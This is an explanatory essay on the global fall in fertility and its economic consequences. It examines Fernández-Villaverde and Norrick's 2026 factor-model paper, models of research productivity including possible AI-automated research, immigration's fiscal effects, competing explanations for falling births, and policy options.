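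It is less certain that fewer startups lead to lower productivity. New firms often introduce new methods, but many are ordinary shops and restaurants that change little. American productivity growth also surged between about 1995 and 2004, even though the startup rate had already been falling for years.

The evidence on research is stronger. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measured research productivity by dividing the growth that research produced by the number of researchers. When they wrote, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. Growth stayed fairly steady because the number of researchers kept rising, which is hard to sustain when the population is shrinking.

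Charles Jones of Stanford, a co-author who also took part in the Hoover seminar, worked out what happens if the number of researchers falls instead. In the simplest version of his model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. This assumes constant returns to existing knowledge, meaning a given number of researchers always adds the same percentage to it.

Suppose knowledge grows by 2% a year at first and the number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year. After t years, knowledge grows at 2% × e^(−0.01t), so its growth rate halves about every 70 years. Adding up all future growth gives:

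final knowledge / initial knowledge = e^(0.02 / 0.01) = e² ≈ 7.4

Knowledge eventually levels off at about 7.4 times its initial level, and living standards stop improving. After a century, knowledge is about 3.5 times its initial level and still growing by 0.7% a year.

Constant returns are an optimistic assumption. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy implies that each 1% increase in knowledge makes further progress about 3% harder. With that adjustment and the same starting numbers, knowledge levels off at only about 1.9 times its initial level.

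### What automated research would change

Jones's result depends on people doing the research. If AI systems can do it too, what matters is the combined research effort of people and machines, which can grow while the population shrinks. Jones mentions this as a possible way to avoid the result.

Under constant returns, knowledge would keep growing by 2% a year if machines simply replaced the researchers who disappear. In the harsher version, total research effort has to grow by 6% a year to sustain the same growth. If people and machines each count for half of that effort and the human part shrinks by 1% a year, the machine part has to grow by 13% a year. Computing power has grown much faster than that for decades. It is less clear whether some steps will still need people. If a drug trial or a factory test can't proceed without them, extra machine researchers will eventually make little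 difference.

On the podcast in November 2024, Fernández-Villaverde complained that AI was "now the solution to everything" and found it hard to see the largest economies growing very fast in 2050. He did not estimate how much AI might add to productivity. By his own growth identity, productivity would have to grow by 4% a year, twice the rate in his slides, to keep American growth at 3% with labor shrinking by 1%. With Penn Wharton's labor forecast, it would have to grow by about 2.9%.

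CBO (2026) includes some faster productivity growth from AI in its ten-year forecast. Betz (2025), in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, explains that the agency bases its forecast of long-run growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) on a weighted average of growth over the previous 25 years, then adjusts for particular policies and changes. This method isn't well suited to a sharp break with the past, so the forecast will probably be too low if AI automates much of research.

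Faster growth would help with debt more reliably than with pensions. Penn Wharton projects that payroll taxes on wages will provide 35% of federal revenue in 2026, and corporate income taxes only 9%. If AI raises profits more than wages, revenue could grow more slowly than GDP unless Congress changes the taxes.

### Can immigration fill the gap?

Fernández-Villaverde doubts it. Immigration can't raise the number of workers in the world, since a worker who moves from Mexico to the United States is one fewer in Mexico. At Hoover he added that immigration had very little correlation with growth per working-age adult in his sample. But his argument about debt depends on total output, which immigrants clearly raise, rather than on output per adult.

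He also argues that immigrants can cost the state more than they pay in. American estimates mostly show the opposite for the federal budget. In 2024, CBO estimated that the recent surge in immigration would reduce federal deficits by about $0.9 trillion over 2024–2034. In February 2026, it calculated that the administration's actions to restrict immigration would add $0.5 trillion to deficits over about a decade. But the surge cost state and local governments about $9 billion net in 2023. The federal estimates also make immigration look somewhat better for the budget than longer-term estimates would, because few recent arrivals will draw a pension within ten years.

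He has a better case in parts of Europe. Denmark's finance ministry estimated that immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants cost the state a net 31 billion kroner in 2018, or about 1.4% of GDP, while those from Western countries made a net contribution of 7 billion. In "Borderless Welfare State", van de Beek and colleagues estimated that the average labor migrant to the Netherlands contributes a net €125,000 over a lifetime, while the average asylum migrant costs €475,000.

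Immigrants' effect on public finances therefore depends largely on whether they work, what they earn and how generous the welfare state is, so the general claim that they are a net cost is too broad. Their effect on productivity also varies. Betz reports that the less-educated workers in the recent surge in immigration to the United States lower average productivity at first, while additional scientists and engineers raise innovation by an amount that grows over ten years.

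### Income per head

The benefit Fernández-Villaverde conceded in his 2021 essays was environmental. He also accepts that GDP per head is still useful for measuring how much each person has to consume, and the outlook is less gloomy by that measure. Penn Wharton projects that American output growth will fall from 1.8% a year in 2027–2036 to 1.3% in 2047–2056. Because population growth slows too, growth per head falls only from roughly 1.4% to 1.2%.

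In poor countries with high fertility, having fewer children can raise incomes. Ashraf, Weil and Wilde simulated this for Nigeria using the UN's medium and low fertility paths. Income per head was 5.6% higher on the low path after 20 years and 11.9% higher after 50, a modest gain of about 0.2% a year. With fewer children to support, families can spend more on each child's schooling and women can work more, while each worker has more land and capital. Total output would be lower, however, if the population ended up more than about 11% smaller.

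Nigeria's result is weak evidence about a country that already has 1.5 children per woman. Lee, Mason and colleagues studied 40 rich and poor countries in "Is Low Fertility Really a Problem?" (2014). They found that government budgets usually do best with fertility above replacement, but consumption per person is highest with fertility somewhat below replacement, after counting the cost of equipping a growing workforce with capital. Fernández-Villaverde can therefore be right about strained public finances even where moderately low fertility makes people better off on average. The consumption finding is much less reassuring for Colombia or South Korea, where fertility is far below replacement.

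Studies of ageing and income also disagree. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no negative relationship across countries between ageing and growth in GDP per head since 1990, and suggested that ageing countries adopt more robots. Maestas, Mullen and Powell compared American states and found that a 10% increase in the share of people over 60 reduced GDP per head by 5.5%. About two-thirds of that reduction came from slower productivity growth, which Fernández-Villaverde's identity would not capture if productivity growth were assumed to stay at 2%.

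## From slides to a research paper: the causes of falling births and the revised claims of 2026

Fernández-Villaverde turned the argument of his slides into a research paper for the Annual Review of Economics, written with Patrick Norrick, by then at Northwestern University. *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) repeats the lecture's main claims, fits a statistical model to fertility in 236 countries and offers a guess about why births are falling. The first version is dated 10 August 2026, and the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of economists, issued it as a working paper on 28 September.

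They were most surprised to find that the recent decline has come mostly from poor and middle-income countries, and from women with less money and schooling. According to a news summary, *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, they put 2025 fertility at 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.35 in Iran. All three figures are lower than those Fernández-Villaverde gave around the London lecture, though Thailand's is higher than the 0.8 he mentioned in conversation with Thompson. Thompson adds that Tokyo now has higher fertility than Mexico City, Bogotá or Santiago.

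### When did the world cross replacement?

The paper is more cautious than the lecture about current fertility. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the world's TFR in 2026 at no more than 2.19, against the UN's 2.23 and a replacement rate of about 2.20. In his London lecture, Fernández-Villaverde put the TFR at 2.17 for 2024, which would mean about 2.11 by 2026 if fertility has kept falling by 0.03 a year. "No more than 2.19" is consistent with 2.11, but it is a much weaker claim. It puts fertility at least 0.01 below replacement, while the lecture put it 0.04 below.

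The new evidence is that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3% (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). The world has roughly 134 million births a year, so removing 1.65 million lowers the total by 1.2%. This reduces the UN's fertility estimate from 2.23 children per woman to about 2.20, which is the replacement rate. For global fertility to be below replacement, the UN must also be overestimating births elsewhere, and the two economists suspect that it does so in some African countries. Late registration could also shrink the shortfall.

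Fernández-Villaverde has since changed the date of the crossing. Most recently, *The Luxury of Children* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026), published in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, places it in "last year", meaning 2025.

| Where | When world fertility fell below replacement |
|---|---|
| London lecture, June 2025 | "Likely" 2023 |
| *Terra Incognita*, August 2026 | "Likely" below "as of 2026"; perhaps 2025, 2026 or 2027 |
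| Foreign Affairs, November 2026 | 2025, stated as fact |

The lecture dates the world's fall below replacement fertility to 2023, but the Foreign Affairs article dates it to 2025. The phrase "as of 2026" is compatible with the lecture, because a world that fell below replacement in 2023 would still be below it three years later. The article also omits a caution from August, when Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick acknowledged that the crossing might not come until 2027. They added that the error in the statistics could be larger than the gap between fertility and replacement, a few hundredths of a child per woman, which is a good reason not to name a year.

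Some journalists then read "as of 2026" as the date when fertility first fell below replacement. For example, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), a Chinese news report from 红星新闻, says in its headline that this may have happened in 2026.

None of this changed his forecast of the peak much. In the paper, population peaks at about 9.0 billion around 2056 if current trends continue. The UN's low-fertility scenario peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053, so his forecast still depends on a path very close to that one.

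Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's guesses about where fertility will settle are similarly low. They expect East Asia to stay near 1 and Latin America to end up around 1.2. They think Northern Europe "might hold near 1.5" and that probably only very religious societies will sustain 1.8. They give no separate figure for Africa or South Asia, where more than half of the world's babies are now born. Fertility in those two regions would also have to fall to roughly 1.5 for the world to reach the low scenario's 1.36 by 2100.

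### The factor model

A single-factor model splits each country's fertility into a part that moves with the rest of the world and a part that is the country's own. In its simplest form:

fertility in a given year = country's own trend + (country's sensitivity × shared component) + remainder

The shared component is a single worldwide series, estimated from changes in fertility that many countries share in the same years. Each country has its own sensitivity to it. If the shared component drops by 0.10 in a year, fertility falls by 0.15 children per woman in a country with a sensitivity of 1.5, and by 0.05 in a country with a sensitivity of 0.5. If a country's fertility keeps falling by more than this, the model assigns the extra decline to the country's own trend.

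Using data from 1950 to 2023, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that the shared component peaked in 1978 and has declined since. Of the 236 country trends, 219 are negative, and none is levelling off. They conclude that these country trends drive fertility down today more than the shared component does.

The 1978 peak is only in the shared component, after the model has allowed for each country's own trend. World fertility itself had been falling since the 1960s. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, a post on an economics blog, suggests birth control as an explanation for the peak, with lags because contraception was often much harder to get in practice than simple accounts imply.

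The model classes a trend as "country-specific" by its timing, so it can't show whether the 219 falling trends share a cause. Suppose the same change, such as cheap contraception or secondary schooling for girls, reached one country in 1980 and another in 2005, and cut fertility by one child in both. A component that moves everywhere at once would miss most of both declines, and the model would record two country-specific trends. In his own work with Delventhal and Guner, Fernández-Villaverde found that fertility declines spread from neighbour to neighbour, which would stagger them in this way.

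The finding that no trend is levelling off should also be treated with some caution, because the data stop in 2023 and it takes several years of data to tell a real turn from noise. South Korea's fertility has since risen two years running, from 0.72 to around 0.8, and a model fitted to data up to 2023 could not include this rise. Fertility there is still extremely low, though, and the rise may be due to women catching up on postponed births.

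### Modern life and the third child

The authors think none of the usual explanations fits a decline this broad. They consider changing norms, smartphones and house prices, and reject the last two as main causes. That leaves norms, "more by elimination than by conviction". They then propose "modernity itself" as an explanation, which they call more speculative.

By this they mean a society built around large organizations and formal credentials. The mechanism is plausible enough. A career in such a society takes long schooling and then steady full-time work. Each additional child interrupts that career again and needs the same expensive education, so a third child becomes expensive. Having no children is less of a financial risk than it was, because people can now rely on a salary and a pension where earlier generations relied on their children. Women have also gained positions outside the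 home faster than men have taken on work inside it.

Whole numbers matter because a couple can't respond to slightly higher costs by having 1.9 children instead of two. Most couples change nothing, and a few have fewer children. The table shows 100 hypothetical women before and after costs rise. Ten who would have had two children have none, and 15 who would have had three have two.

| Number of children | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
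|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women before | 10 | 15 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 2.10 |
| Women after | 20 | 15 | 45 | 10 | 10 | 1.75 |

Three-quarters of the women have exactly as many children as before, yet the group has gone from replacement to well below it.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick go further and write that "it takes very little" to move a generation from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman, which is harder to accept. Such a fall means 50 fewer children per 100 women. If it came entirely from women having none instead of two, childlessness would rise by 25 percentage points. A small change can have so large an effect only if a great many couples are nearly indifferent between having another child and not having one. Where couples' wishes vary widely, few are nearly indifferent at any moment, so the average changes gradually even though children come in whole numbers.

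The conjecture also fits poorly with the paper's main finding. Sweden has considerably more children per woman than Colombia, where many more people work informally or for themselves. If large organizations and credentials lower fertility, Sweden should have fewer. The authors can answer that Swedish men do more at home, but then relations between men and women explain much of the difference. Modernity has also spread almost everywhere, so it is hard to find a country without it for comparison.

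They also argue that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1. When a good is scarce, its price rises and firms make more of it, but parents receive very little of the tax their children will later pay. Decades ago, the economist Richard Easterlin proposed a possible way for fertility to recover: people born into small generations face less competition for jobs, so they earn more and can afford larger families. This fits the American baby boom well, but it has not raised fertility back to 2.1 in Japan or Italy, where generations have been shrinking for a long time.

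### Rival explanations

The textbook explanation for falling fertility, rising income and schooling, fits recent evidence poorly. Countries with higher incomes and more education tend to have lower fertility. But *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (2025) finds that within countries over the past 60 years, larger falls in fertility are only weakly associated with larger gains in income, schooling or survival. It points instead to marriage and inheritance customs and the spread of norms. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, likewise find that later fertility declines began at very different levels of income.

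Many economists now look at what people want from life to explain falling births. In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, Kearney and Levine (2025) add social norms and each generation's experiences to the standard model, in which couples weigh the cost of children against other things they could buy or do. They compare generations to avoid the distortion from postponed births, and find that later generations have smaller families and more childlessness. They attribute this to "shifting priorities", in which parenthood has lost its central place to careers, leisure and other ways of living, and argue that this shift matters more than the costs or policies of any particular year.

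Fernández-Villaverde used to say much the same. In 2024 he told his university's magazine, The Penn Gazette, that raising children was "no longer a priority for many young people" (*Demographic winter is coming*). The idea's weakness is that researchers often reach it by ruling out all other explanations.

Claudia Goldin, who won the 2023 Nobel prize in economics for her work on women in the labour market, looks instead at relations between men and women. Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, argues that women gained more autonomy while many men still preferred a traditional household. A woman who expects to do most of the childcare risks her career by having a child. If she can't tell whether a man will share the work, she may wait, sometimes until it is too late. Pringle (2026), in *Women want ‘dads,’ not ‘duds’*, gives the popular version, in which births rise when men credibly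 show they will be dependable fathers. She finds the economics less straightforward.

Goldin's argument is close to the mismatch in the modernity conjecture, but she applies it mainly to rich countries between the 1970s and the early 2000s and only suggests that related factors may affect poorer ones. Her argument explains the later falls less well. In Finland, one of the most egalitarian countries in the world, fertility fell from almost 1.9 in 2010 to below 1.3 in 2024.

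When explaining falling births, most economists leave out the possibility that more women now have medical difficulty conceiving or carrying a child. *What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the U.S.?* (Bradley, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Atlanta Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, used a national survey to compare generations of American women at the same ages. It found that this difficulty has increased in every generation since the baby boomers. The desire to have children also fell sharply, but only in Gen Z, whose oldest members were about ten when American fertility began its long decline in 2007.

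If they are right, changing wishes can't explain the first decade of that decline. Kearney and Levine could reply that people may still want children but put other things first. The study compares women of the same age, so the increase can't be due to women trying to conceive later and having more trouble. Better diagnosis could still explain part of it, and the study covers only the United States. A medical change would have to be very sudden to explain Colombia's fall.

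Smartphones fit the timing best. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) argue that once enough teenagers socialise by phone, the rest have little reason to go out, which leads to fewer unplanned pregnancies. To test whether phones were a cause, they used differences in broadband and 4G coverage, which is patchier in hilly areas, and found an effect on American teenage births. Axios' *The iPhone lowered the birth rate, new paper finds* (2026) reports a similar result for the iPhone, strongest among teenagers and young adults. Because teenage births are more common among poorer women, phones could explain part of the pattern that puzzles Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick.

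But teenagers account for a small share of births, and many of them will have children later. XYZ's *Are smartphones the main cause of the fertility crisis?*, a response to a Financial Times article that suggested falls of up to 30%, estimates a much smaller effect and finds none in some countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick themselves conclude that phones speed up the decline more than they cause it, which seems about right.

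### What could governments do?

In his earlier lectures, Fernández-Villaverde looked for remedies in housing and education, among other things. He and Norrick are less hopeful about housing in the paper, where they call the effect of house prices ambiguous because higher prices make owners richer and renters poorer. That is true of the population as a whole, but people in their twenties mostly rent, so cheaper housing could still encourage first births. He is still as critical of education, and he and Norrick attribute part of East Asia's low fertility to its "toxic education systems."

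He has also turned against some popular subsidies. The notes to his podcast interview with Works in Progress, an online magazine, list "the problems with childcare subsidies" and the search for "the most elastic baby", meaning the birth that responds most to policy. The general difficulty with subsidies is that most of the money goes to parents who would have had the child anyway. Suppose a government pays $20,000 per birth and births rise from 100 to 104. It has then spent $2.08 million on four extra children, or $520,000 each.

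Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood in its 2026 financial year. That is over S$230,000 for every baby born there, although much of it presumably goes to families with older children. Fertility fell from 0.97 to 0.87 in 2025. Singapore shows that large spending can coincide with a steep fall, but nobody knows what fertility would have been without the money. It therefore can't serve as what Aris calls the control group for the theory that people would have more children if they could afford them.

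The explanations imply different policies. If the cause is medical difficulty, the response is fertility treatment and research into what causes the difficulty. If Goldin is right, births depend on how men behave at home, which governments can influence a little through fathers' leave. Governments can do much less if priorities have shifted, and least if the modernity conjecture is right, because raising births would then require reorganising careers and schooling. In the invented group of 100 women, returning from 1.75 to 2.10 children per woman through third children alone would require 35 of the 45 mothers of two to have another. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conclude that, unless societies find a way to reorganise, "we had better learn to handle it". They add that AI or a changing mix of people in the population could alter the outlook.

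### Reception

Most of the coverage repeated the paper's findings without testing them. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) kept the word "likely" in its subheading, while Aris's headline stated the drop as fact. Molano wrote in *Invierno demográfico* (2026), published in the Mexican newspaper El Financiero, that he would vote to give Fernández-Villaverde the Nobel prize. He also misunderstood the argument, writing that fertility has been speeding up in many developed countries. Fernández-Villaverde's point is that many rich countries now have higher fertility than many poor ones, which can happen while fertility falls in both.

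Pieter Garicano raised a more useful challenge in the interview itself, published by Works in Progress as *The economics of the baby bust*. He pointed out that South Korea had lost roughly two million working-age people in six years, yet its output was still growing well and its government could borrow more cheaply than in 2018 or 2019. Fernández-Villaverde replied that the country is doing well but much worse than it used to. He could have added that the smallest generations are still children. The 230,000 Koreans born in 2023 will not enter the labor market until the 2040s.

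His latest article, *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026), appeared on 30 November in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. According to the summary above it, he and Norrick "estimate" that modernity is behind the trends. They estimated the trends, but their explanation is still a conjecture.
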